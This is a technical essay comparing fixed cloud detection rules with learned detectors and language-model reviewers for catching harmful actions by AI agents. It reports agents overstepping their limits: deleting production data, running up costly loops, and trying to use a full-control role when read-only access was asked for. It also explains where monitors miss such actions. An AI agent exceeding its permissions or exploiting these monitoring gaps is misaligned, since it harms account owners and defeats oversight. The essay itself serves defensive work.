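Each new cloud service brings its own action names, and a rule can't match a name that its author didn't know. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* shows how a rule set grows to cover one. It looks for changes to AI agents that a company has already deployed on Bedrock. Someone who rewrites the instructions of a trusted agent can influence everyone who uses it without creating anything new. The rule matches eight successful calls:

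| What changes | Calls |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions and settings | `UpdateAgent` |
| Its connections to functions or APIs ("action groups") | `CreateAgentActionGroup`, `UpdateAgentActionGroup` |
| The other agents it works with | `AssociateAgentCollaborator`, `UpdateAgentCollaborator` |
| The version that applications reach under a given name | `CreateAgentAlias`, `UpdateAgentAlias` |
| Whether the new configuration takes effect | `PrepareAgent` |

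No rule for policies or trails would match any of these. Elastic deliberately left `CreateAgent` out of its rule for changes because it considers new agents a weaker signal. Its separate rule for new agents ignores role sessions, so neither rule matches a `CreateAgent` call by `ops-agent`. The first rule may still raise an alert soon afterwards, since a new agent normally needs a `PrepareAgent` call.

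The list can't cover every way of changing an agent's behaviour. An action group may connect the agent to a Lambda function, and updating that function's code changes what the agent can do without any of the eight calls. The change at 0:08 in the November intrusion was of this kind. Elastic advises people to review the connected functions, but only after an alert.

The rule is also a first-seen rule, meant to ignore familiar activity. If `ops-agent` updates a Bedrock agent every week, the rule could miss a harmful update by the same role. Elastic suggests exempting known automation roles if they cause repeated false positives, but that would increase the risk of missing a harmful update.

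Rules can arrive long after a service does. AWS opened Bedrock agents to all customers in November 2023, but Elastic's rule for newly created agents dates from 2026. Each customer must then install and enable the rule. Incidents often prompt new rules. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that involved eight identities in four accounts over 16 days. The two new detections Elastic wrote for it came too late to help that victim, though they may help others.

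A customer can reduce its dependence on such updates by listing what an agent normally does, instead of what attackers do:

```
the caller is an agent's role
and the combination of service and action
    is not on the list for that role
```

This rule would flag an agent's first call to a service newer than the rule itself. A similar list for the compromised user in the November case would probably have flagged the attempts to assume roles at 0:06. It might have missed the change to the function, because working with functions seems to have been part of that user's job. The list also needs an update whenever the agent's task changes, so it suits an agent with a narrow job better than a general assistant.

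### Harm spread over many calls

Some harm comes from calls that are each acceptable on their own. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives an example in its 2026 list for language model applications. An agent rereads its growing conversation at every turn, so the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rose evenly, the 100 turns would cost about $25 in total. A rule that flagged any request over $1 would flag none of these requests, even if a thousand such sessions cost $25,000.

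SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a related problem simulated by the security company Forcepoint. A research agent read a manipulated source that kept suggesting further topics. Without limits, it made 500 tool calls at a simulated two cents each, totaling $10. With a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics and an automatic stop, it made one call. Forcepoint chose the price and the cap of 500 calls for the demonstration, so the $10 is a poor guide to real losses. The comparison is more useful because the rules that stopped the agent tracked the whole run.

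A running total also has to cover the right group of calls. Brucato and Clark count 19 principals in the November intrusion: five users and 14 sessions of six roles. Suppose a rule raises an alert at 20 failed calls and therefore allows 19 without one:

| What the rule counts by | Separate counters | Failed calls possible without an alert |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users and individual sessions | 19 | 361 |
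| Users and roles | 11 | 209 |
| The whole account | 1 | 19 |

The last option would raise many false alarms in a busy account unless its limit were much higher, so a team might use one limit per role and another for the whole account. Counting by network address would not have worked in this case, because the attacker used a tool that changed the address with every request. It might have worked in another intrusion, which the security company Sygnia investigated. According to Express Computer's *AI supercharges cloud attacks*, several credentials in that intrusion were active almost simultaneously from the same source and with the same user agent. A team can't know in advance which grouping it will need.

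Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) calls static signatures insufficient for AI systems. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, sells help with detection. It recommends looking for unusual sequences of tool calls, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside API, and for sudden jumps in the amount of text a model processes. Fixed rules can detect both, the first by matching the sequence and the second by setting a threshold. Mandiant's criticism applies mainly to lists of known bad items, such as hashes of harmful files.

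### Harm within granted permissions

An agent can also do damage without gaining permissions or tampering with logs. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved. The agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, which cost its owner about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions.

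Nothing in that description would match a rule for escalation or audit tampering. A simple threshold would have matched:

```
for each agent, over the last 60 minutes:
    n = number of calls on the list of expensive calls
    alert or stop the agent if n >= 1,000
```

At 250 calls a minute and $3.33 a call, the agent would have reached this limit after four minutes, at a cost of about $3,300. If the rule ran on the log and its alert came five to ten minutes later, the cost would have risen to between $7,500 and $11,700 before anyone knew. The limit therefore works better in the program that passes on the agent's calls, where it can stop the loop.

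The right limit depends on the agent's normal work. A limit of 1,000 is well above what an agent needs if it makes 200 expensive calls in its busiest hour. An agent that processes 5,000 invoices at the end of each month would need a higher limit on those days, or a limit on repeated calls about the same invoice, which would still catch a loop.

Theft can look much like a loop in the log. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that someone with stolen keys made over 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours, at a cost of nearly $1 million. That averages at least 17 calls a second. The same threshold would have matched within a minute, although the match wouldn't have shown whether the cause was theft or a loop. The article also describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. A cost limit can't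 catch such tests, but a rule that flags the first use of a key from a new network address might.

Deletion is harder to deal with because a single call can do the damage. In 2026 the software company PocketOS lost production data when an AI agent deleted it through Railway, the company's hosting platform. PocketOS had intended the agent's token for managing domain names, but the token gave access to Railway's whole API, including calls that delete storage, in both test and production environments. Railway didn't require confirmation before the deletion.

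A rule for privilege escalation would have found nothing, since the token had these permissions from the start. This rule would have matched:

```
the caller is an agent
and the call deletes a database, a storage volume or a backup
and the resource is on the production list
```

CloudTrail doesn't record calls to Railway, so the rule would have needed Railway's own log or a program that intercepts calls to the platform. To help, the rule would also have had to block the call or require approval. On AWS, the names of such calls are usually as clear as `StopLogging`. For example, `DeleteVolume` deletes a storage volume and `DeleteDBInstance` deletes a database. The list of production resources takes more work, because a deletion record may identify the resource only by a random-looking code.

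Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* suggests that such cases are common among reported incidents. The company examined more than 7,200 public reports and confirmed 344 cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026, of which 188 (55%) involved no outside attacker. Among 137 cases in which an agent damaged a real system, lost money or acted without authorisation, about half (65 in Cyera's text, 69 in its chart) involved deleted data or code.

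Cyera sells data security software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to lost data. Public reports are also more likely to cover a deleted database than an agent that quietly gave a role too many permissions, so the figures can't show how often each kind of harm occurs. But they do show that rules limited to permissions and logs miss a type of damage that has happened many times.

### Familiar calls in a 72-hour intrusion

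Express Computer reports that the attacker in Sygnia's case relied on well-known methods and needed about 72 hours to gain broad control of an AWS environment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, the attacker got in with an access key obtained through a weak internet-facing application, and wanted to extort money. Several activities also appear in the November intrusion:

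| Activity | November 2025 | Sygnia's case | Rule family that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New access keys | Yes | Yes | Escalation |
| New users | Yes | Yes | Escalation, once the user gets permissions |
| Reading stored passwords and other secrets | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Changing code or deployment files | Function code | Deployment files | Escalation, for function code |
| Blocking access to storage | Not reported | Yes | Neither |
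| Reducing services to zero capacity | Not reported | Yes | Neither |
| Emptying message queues | Not reported | Yes | Neither |

The first two rows are encouraging for fixed rules. Both attackers created keys and users to keep their access. Even an attacker who works faster has to make these API calls, which leave clear records that published rules already match.

Risky secret reads are harder to flag because programs read secrets constantly. It would help to flag any caller that reads more than a set number of different secrets, since an ordinary program needs only a few and someone searching the account reads many. The last three rows need rules that account for which resources are important. For example, reducing a service to zero capacity is normal at night in a test account, where it saves money, but serious for a payment system at noon. A rule could flag the call when it sets capacity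 to zero for a service on a list of production services.

Such rules for changes to resources would also flag honest mistakes. If `ops-agent` confused the two accounts and shut down the payment system, its record would meet the same conditions as the attacker's.

### What a coverage percentage measures

Companies often describe the reach of their rules as a percentage of MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques that includes *Impair Defenses*. ATT&CK groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose, such as keeping access or collecting data. Rule authors label their rules accordingly. Elastic, for example, labels its rule on changed Bedrock agents "Persistence", the tactic of keeping access. The usual calculation is:

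```
coverage = techniques with at least one rule / techniques counted
```

A coverage percentage depends heavily on the list of techniques it is measured against. If a company has rules for 30 techniques, its coverage is 15% of a list of 200, but 50% of a list of the 60 that apply to its cloud accounts. The percentage is useful for finding techniques that have no rule, as long as the list stays the same.

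It says much less about how many harmful calls the rules catch. A rule for `StopLogging` is enough to count the technique of disabling cloud logs as covered, although someone could narrow a trail with `PutEventSelectors` instead. A rule also counts if it is broken, or if the log it reads never arrives. To estimate recall, a team would multiply each technique's share of harmful calls by the share of those calls that its rule catches, and add up the results. With invented numbers:

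| Technique | Share of harmful calls | Share the rule catches | Contribution to recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changing logs | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Adding keys or permissions | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| Changing function code | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Reading secrets | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Deleting data | 50% | No rule | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 11.6% |

Four of the five techniques have a rule, so coverage is 80%, but the rules catch only about 12% of harmful calls. A perfect rule for changed logs would leave coverage at 80% and add 0.2 percentage points to recall. A rule that caught 80% of deletions would raise recall to about 52%. In practice, nobody knows the shares in the second column well, which is probably one reason companies quote coverage rather than recall.

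ATT&CK also describes what attackers do, while more than half of Cyera's cases had no outside attacker. Some of its techniques still apply to such cases, since a rule for destroyed data can match an agent's mistake, but others don't. Express Computer reports that all the methods in Sygnia's case were in ATT&CK, mostly under the tactics of running code, exploring the environment, stealing credentials and collecting data. Rules for permission changes and stopped logs mainly detect other tactics, so a company could have complete rules for both and still detect little of that intrusion's main activity.

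A rule set with low coverage can still catch an intrusion. Unit 42 describes an attacker who used AI agents and more than 50 ATT&CK techniques in less than ten hours. Suppose a company had rules for only ten of those techniques, and each rule had an independent 50% chance of matching. The chance that at least one would match is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. Real rules aren't independent, because one missing log can disable several of them, and the first match may come late. But a rule set has many chances to catch a long intrusion and only one to catch an agent that deletes the wrong database.

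## Learned detectors compared with fixed rules

A learned detector is a model, fitted to data, that scores how unusual or dangerous a call is. People choose what it reads and which scores raise an alert, but they don't write the condition itself. Three kinds are relevant to agents that run cloud infrastructure:

| Detector | Input | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural baseline | Log records of an identity's calls | The account's own past calls, without labels | How unlikely a call is, and what is unusual about it |
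| Supervised risk score | Features of a change, such as the permissions it grants | Past changes that already have a score or label | A number for the new change |
| Language-model review | The user's request, the proposed action and written criteria | Mostly general text, since the criteria come as instructions | A verdict, usually with a written reason |

### Learning what is normal for an identity

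GuardDuty, AWS's threat detector, includes a behavioural baseline. According to AWS's *How you can use Amazon GuardDuty to detect suspicious activity*, the model behind it is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each example into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild common combinations more accurately than unusual ones, so it can estimate how probable a new call is. Training it doesn't require anyone to label past calls as harmful or harmless.

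For each call, GuardDuty does roughly the following:

1. It reads the CloudTrail record, including the caller, the location and the API operation.
2. The model estimates how likely this combination is, given the account's past activity.
3. GuardDuty considers whether the call matters for security, for instance because attackers use it to gain permissions.
4. If the call is unusual enough and relevant enough, GuardDuty raises a "finding", its term for an alert.

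Suppose `ops-agent` updates functions every day from one network, and one night it uses a different network to add a user to an administrators' group. The finding would list that call and any other unusual calls the role made within several minutes, and show which succeeded. It would also name the properties that were unusual for the role and for the whole account. For comparison, it would group normal behaviour into frequent (daily or weekly), infrequent (a few times a month) and rare (less than once a month).

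A first-seen rule would flag any new value in the fields it checks. AWS says its model can accept an action that an identity takes for the first time, if the action fits the identity's expected work.

AWS also reports that the model, introduced in 2021, reduced alerts on anomalous account activity by over 50% on average and expanded coverage by over 300%. Neither figure is a false positive rate, and AWS doesn't say whether the drop in alerts came from fewer false alarms, fewer true ones or both.

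### Two GuardDuty findings side by side

GuardDuty also has findings that appear to be fixed rules. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes one for disabled logging by its condition alone, while it attributes the one for privilege escalation to the machine learning model:

| | Disabled logging | Anomalous privilege escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `Stealth:IAMUser/CloudTrailLoggingDisabled` | `PrivilegeEscalation:IAMUser/AnomalousBehavior` |
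| What triggers it | Someone disables a trail | Someone makes a call that can widen permissions, in an unusual way |
| Examples | Deleting or updating a trail, or deleting the bucket that holds its logs | `AddUserToGroup`, `PutUserPolicy` |
| Depends on past behaviour | Apparently not | Yes |
| Default severity | Low | Medium |

The division makes sense, because people rarely disable a trail but change permissions all the time.

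If `ops-agent` deleted and replaced a trail every Friday, the logging finding should appear every week, but a learned baseline could come to treat the deletion as normal. GuardDuty applies both methods to logging. A separate learned finding, `DefenseEvasion:IAMUser/AnomalousBehavior`, covers unusual calls that weaken defences. AWS gives `StopLogging` as an example for the learned finding but not for the logging finding, although the word "disabled" should cover it. A team that relies on the logging finding can check this by stopping a trail in a test account.

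Elastic currently rates a stopped CloudTrail trail as high severity, whereas GuardDuty rates a disabled one as low. A team that reads only GuardDuty findings of medium severity or above would miss the disabled trail.

### The self-granting finding that AWS retired

In May 2019, AWS (2019) announced the GuardDuty finding `PrivilegeEscalation:IAMUser/AdministrativePermissions`, which appeared when a user or role tried to assign itself a highly permissive policy. This is close to the narrowest version of the policy attachment rule in the escalation section, except that it also covered failed attempts. GuardDuty rated failed attempts low severity and successful ones medium.

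AWS retired the finding on 12 March 2021, along with 12 others, and AWS's *Retired finding types* (2025) says that customers can't reactivate it. In the same month, AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces new machine learning capability* (2021) announced eight "AnomalousBehavior" findings, including the one for privilege escalation in the table above. AWS says that the new findings replace some of the old ones but doesn't specify which replaces which, so the learned escalation finding is the closest successor but not an exact replacement.

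The two would probably treat these calls differently:

| Call by `ops-agent` | Finding from 2019 | Learned finding |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches `AdministratorAccess` to its own role for the first time | Yes | Likely |
| Does so again after months of similar changes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Attaches `AdministratorAccess` to `report-builder` for the first time | No | Likely |
| Adds `maria` to a group from an unfamiliar network | No | Likely |

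The learned finding covers more ways of gaining permissions, but it triggers only when the call is unusual. A customer who wants an alert every time an identity gives itself broad permissions has to write a separate rule.

### Scoring a permission change

A supervised model learns from examples that come with an answer. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, 2026) uses 534 observations from a dedicated AWS test account. They cover policy attachments, new policy versions, removed permissions boundaries, changes to storage and key policies, and similar events. Each has a score for how urgently an analyst should review it.

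Elsharkawy fitted three models to these scores. One reads 15 features of the policy, such as how broad its permissions are. Another adds 13 features of the environment, such as whether administrator roles exist. The full model adds 14 features of behaviour from CloudTrail, including failed calls, the user agent and whether the caller signed in with a second factor. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that 30 cases counted as high priority in a simulated review queue:

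| Model | Average error of the score | High-priority cases in the top 25 | High-priority cases in the top 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy only | 4.9 | 20 | 23 |
| Policy and environment | 4.5 | 20 | 30 |
| Policy, environment and behaviour | 1.3 | 24 | 28 |

The full model estimated the scores far more accurately than the model without behaviour, but its lead was less consistent in the review queue. The model without behaviour found all 30 cases in the top 50, while the full model missed two.

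The main experiment used 207 pairs of events with the same policy and environment but different behaviour. The full model ranked the suspicious event above the harmless one in 200 pairs (96.6%). The policy-only model gave both events in each pair the same score because its inputs were identical. A fixed rule that reads only the policy would have the same limitation, but fixed rules can also test for failed calls or a missing second factor.

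The experiment's main weakness is that a fixed formula, not an analyst, assigned the scores. The formula used the breadth of the permissions, the possible damage, how unfamiliar the sign-in was and the timing of the activity. Because the scores depended partly on behaviour, a model with access to behavioural data was bound to predict them better. To some extent it relearned the formula, and a company that already had a formula it trusted could apply that directly without the model.

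The test was also easier than it looks. The data contain only 12 patterns of behaviour, five harmless and seven suspicious. Elsharkawy kept related policies from appearing in both the training and test data but did not do the same for behaviour patterns, so most of the patterns in the test data were probably also in the training data. Elsharkawy acknowledges that the experiment doesn't cover new behaviour or accounts from other organisations.

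The model's explanations are a real advantage. Its score is a sum, so an analyst can see how much each feature contributed. In one pair, both callers attached a policy with full administrator permissions. One used an established role, the web console and a second factor. The other had no second factor, used an unfamiliar program and had just failed to list IAM settings:

| Part of the score | Harmless version | Suspicious version |
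|---|---:|---:|
| Starting value | 20.30 | 20.30 |
| Policy | −2.78 | −2.78 |
| Environment | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Behaviour | −0.71 | +7.08 |
| Total | 16.32 | 24.11 |

The policy lowers the score even though it allows everything. Because the score is a sum, an unfamiliar program also adds the same amount whether the policy grants full control or read-only access. A fixed rule can instead join the two conditions with "and", so that the program matters only when the policy is powerful.

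The behaviour features could cause false alarms for agents. Elsharkawy's false positives included administrators who did legitimate maintenance with unfamiliar command-line tools, and a new agent could look similar. A record of what is normal for each identity might correct this, but the model has none. Elsharkawy removed the features for first-time actions and for departures from a caller's habits because they had the same value throughout the data.

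### A language model as reviewer

A language model can read the request that led to an action. Neither CloudTrail nor a policy contains that request. *AgentTrust* (2026) prints the instructions it gives to such a reviewer. The model receives the proposed action, the tool, the parameters and any available context. It rates five dimensions: data exposure, system impact, credential risk, reversibility, and whether the action goes beyond the task. It returns a verdict (allow, warn, block or review), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason of one or two sentences. The model writes the confidence figure itself, so 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right.

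The AI company Anthropic uses a reviewer like this in its coding assistant, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project.
2. For anything else, a language model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the model looks at it again and reasons step by step.
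4. If the model still objects, the program blocks the action and tells the agent why. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. This makes the reviewer less likely to approve an action because of the agent's arguments or instructions hidden in a file. The criteria include more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as disabling logs.

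The quick check alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The second look reduced this to 0.4%, but the complete system missed nine of 52 real actions (17%) in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. The same mistake could occur if someone asked a cloud agent to "sort out the access problem" and it attached a much broader policy than necessary. The stricter fixed rule for agents avoids this mistake because it flags every policy attachment, whether or not the user agreed to it.

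In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same system on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to cancel "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent tried 253 actions that changed something. The system blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones and let through 81.0% of the harmful ones. More than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project, which the fixed rules allow without review. Of the 160 actions the model reviewed, it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones and let through 70.3% of the harmful ones.

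Ji and colleagues stress that their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Their test environment also stored its simulated jobs and cloud files in local project files, so editing a file had the same effect as running a command. On AWS, editing a local file can't delete a stored object, though the edit would matter more if the file were a template that a pipeline later applies automatically.

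OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. It checks only actions that would leave a restricted environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests in a sample that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% approximates a false positive rate, although users sometimes approve harmful actions. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task.

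For a direct comparison with text patterns, there is *StepShield* (2026), a test set in which 8.1% of the cases are harmful. Its pattern-based detector caught 86% of those but flagged 78% of the harmless cases as well. The language model did better on both counts. These are the main results side by side:

| Reviewer and test | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, real use | 0.4% | 17% |
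| Ji and colleagues, all ambiguous actions | 19.8% | 81.0% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, real requests and synthetic harm | 0.9% | 9.7% |
| *StepShield*, language model | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| *StepShield*, text patterns | 78% | 14% |

The results vary partly because the tests differ. Most everyday actions are easy to approve, while ambiguous ones are hard even when they are harmless. The 78% for text patterns is also weak evidence about well-made cloud rules, because a rule that tests for one exact action, such as `StopLogging`, would flag hardly any ordinary calls.

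Even a 0.4% false alarm rate is high when a person has to read each alert. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, as in the false alarm section, about 2% of alerts would be correct with Anthropic's figures, and less than 0.2% with *StepShield*'s. A false block before the call is less disruptive, because the agent can often try another way without involving anyone.

People don't necessarily catch more dangerous commands than a model does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the model blocked 89% of the same commands. They weren't working on their own systems, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. It still recommends that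 people review important changes to production infrastructure themselves.

In a case from Anthropic's internal use, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewer detected that the role didn't match the request. A fixed rule for powerful roles could also have flagged this, but it would not have caught a less obvious mismatch, such as a role with write access to the billing data.

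### New agents, drift, cost and unseen methods

| | Fixed rule | Baseline | Supervised score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | Works at once | Little or no history | Works if the training data resemble it | Works at once |
| Changes over time | Only when people edit it | Adapts to recent behaviour | Needs new training | Can change with each model update |
| Explanation | The tests that matched | What was unusual | Depends on the model; a sum in Elsharkawy's | A written reason |
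| Main cost | Upkeep by people | Collecting history | Labelled examples | A charge for each review |
| Earliest result | Before the call | After the log record arrives | After the log record arrives | Before the call |
| Unseen method | Missed unless the rule is broad | Caught if it looks unusual | Uncertain | Caught if the model understands the effect |

When an agent's role is new, a baseline can compare it with the rest of the account. This helps little if the other roles belong to people, because an agent that makes hundreds of calls an hour will look strange even when it is doing its job. If a company creates a new role for every task, the baseline never learns much about any of them. Giving each agent one lasting role avoids this.

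A learned baseline adapts to planned changes without anyone editing it, but it can also come to treat an attack as normal. For example, GuardDuty reports a finding when someone uses a rented server's credentials from elsewhere. AWS says that if the activity continues from the same outside address, the model learns to treat it as expected and the findings for that address stop. The model reassesses what it has learned as behaviour changes, but if nobody reads the first few findings, a thief who stays at one address may not trigger any more. A fixed rule would keep raising alerts until someone added an exception.

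Language models can also drift because the vendor changes the model or its instructions. Anthropic has given its reviewer more context since Ji and colleagues tested it, so their figures may no longer apply. Results can also differ between repeated runs. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), one small model allowed more forbidden actions than a simpler review method in one run, and in another it failed six cases that had previously succeeded. A larger model blocked every forbidden action but rejected some permitted requests in every run. The paper recommends testing each change against a fixed set of both permitted and forbidden requests, and checking separately that the model returns a usable answer. If it doesn't, the program needs a default, and the safe default for a call that widens permissions is to refuse it.

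An analyst can check a rule's explanation for flagging a call against the record. They can also check GuardDuty's list of unusual properties, though the list doesn't show whether the call was harmful. A language model's explanation is the easiest to read but the hardest to verify, because it may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

**Cost and delay.** In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a language model took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve or reject an action and cost about $0.019 per task. An agent that needed 300 approvals a day would wait about 16 minutes in total. AgentSpec's rule checks took about three milliseconds. Baselines and scores that read CloudTrail have the same delay as log rules.

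The main advantage of a learned baseline is that it doesn't need a list of attacks, so it could flag a call to a service that no published rule covers yet. But a new attack method can also look like ordinary activity, as the changed function code in the November 2025 intrusion might have. Elsharkawy's full model scored some suspicious events too low when the caller spaced out the calls.

A language model may recognise a harmful command from its likely effect if that effect is visible. *Shall We Approve?* describes a user who asked an agent to run a database update. The command also deleted three tables, but Claude Code's reviewer allowed it because the user had asked for exactly that command. The paper's own system first runs the command in an isolated copy and gives the reviewer a short report of the changes. With that report, the system blocked the command. An isolated copy of a whole cloud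 account is much harder to provide. A CloudFormation change set comes closest, but it covers only changes made through a template.

### Rules for a short list and a ranking for the rest

Many of these weaknesses matter less if the model doesn't decide about the most dangerous calls. A team could combine the two like this:

```
if the call is on the short list:
    alert at once, whatever the model's score
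else if it matches a broad rule:
    score it and add it to the queue
else:
    keep it in the log

every day: a person reads the 20 highest scores
```

The short list should contain calls that are rare and serious enough to justify reading every alert. For `ops-agent`, it might include stopping, deleting or narrowing a trail, attaching any policy to its own role, attaching `AdministratorAccess` to any identity, and deleting a production database. The broad rules cover calls that are often harmless, such as those that attach other policies, create access keys, pass roles or change function code.

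Suppose an account has 20 harmful calls in 30 days (all numbers are invented). The short list raises 30 alerts and catches six of them. The broad rules match another 12,000 calls, including ten harmful ones. The last four match nothing. If the model places seven of the ten among the calls that people read, the result is:

| What people read | Calls read in 30 days | Harmful calls caught |
|---|---:|---:|
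| The short list | 30 | 6 |
| The short list and 600 random matches of the broad rules | 630 | 6.5 on average |
| The short list and the 600 highest-ranked matches | 630 | 13 |
| The short list and all matches of the broad rules | 12,030 | 16 |

At three minutes a call, the ranked version takes about 32 hours a month and the last version takes about 600. Ranking the calls with a language model at $0.019 each would cost $228 a month. The model would be useful here even if it weren't very accurate, as long as it did much better than random choice.

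The order of the steps matters. In Elsharkawy's example, the harmless attachment of full administrator permissions scored 16.32, below the average of about 20. A team that ranked every call by score would have put it below many smaller changes. If the short list is applied first, the attachment would reach a person every time, who could still use the score to decide how quickly to react.

Ranking once a day is too slow for a two-hour intrusion. The team could also send an immediate alert for any score above a high threshold, and check how often these alerts occur before relying on them.

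Harmful calls that the model ranks too low are difficult to find. In the example, three harmful calls are among the 11,400 that nobody reads. If someone checked five of these at random every day, the chance of finding at least one harmful call in a month would be about 4%. A better test is to stage harmful calls in a test account, add their records to the queue and see where the model ranks them. For instance, the team could change the code of a function that has an administrator role. If the model regularly ranked that record outside the top 20, the team could move the call to the short list, but only for functions with powerful roles.

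Claude Code combines rules and a model in a similar way, but some of its rules allow actions instead of raising alerts. An allow rule that is too broad keeps the model from checking the actions it covers. Anthropic therefore ignores rules in auto mode that would permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows any Python command. In the combined design, exempting the whole `ops-agent` role would likewise let its calls bypass both the short list and the model.
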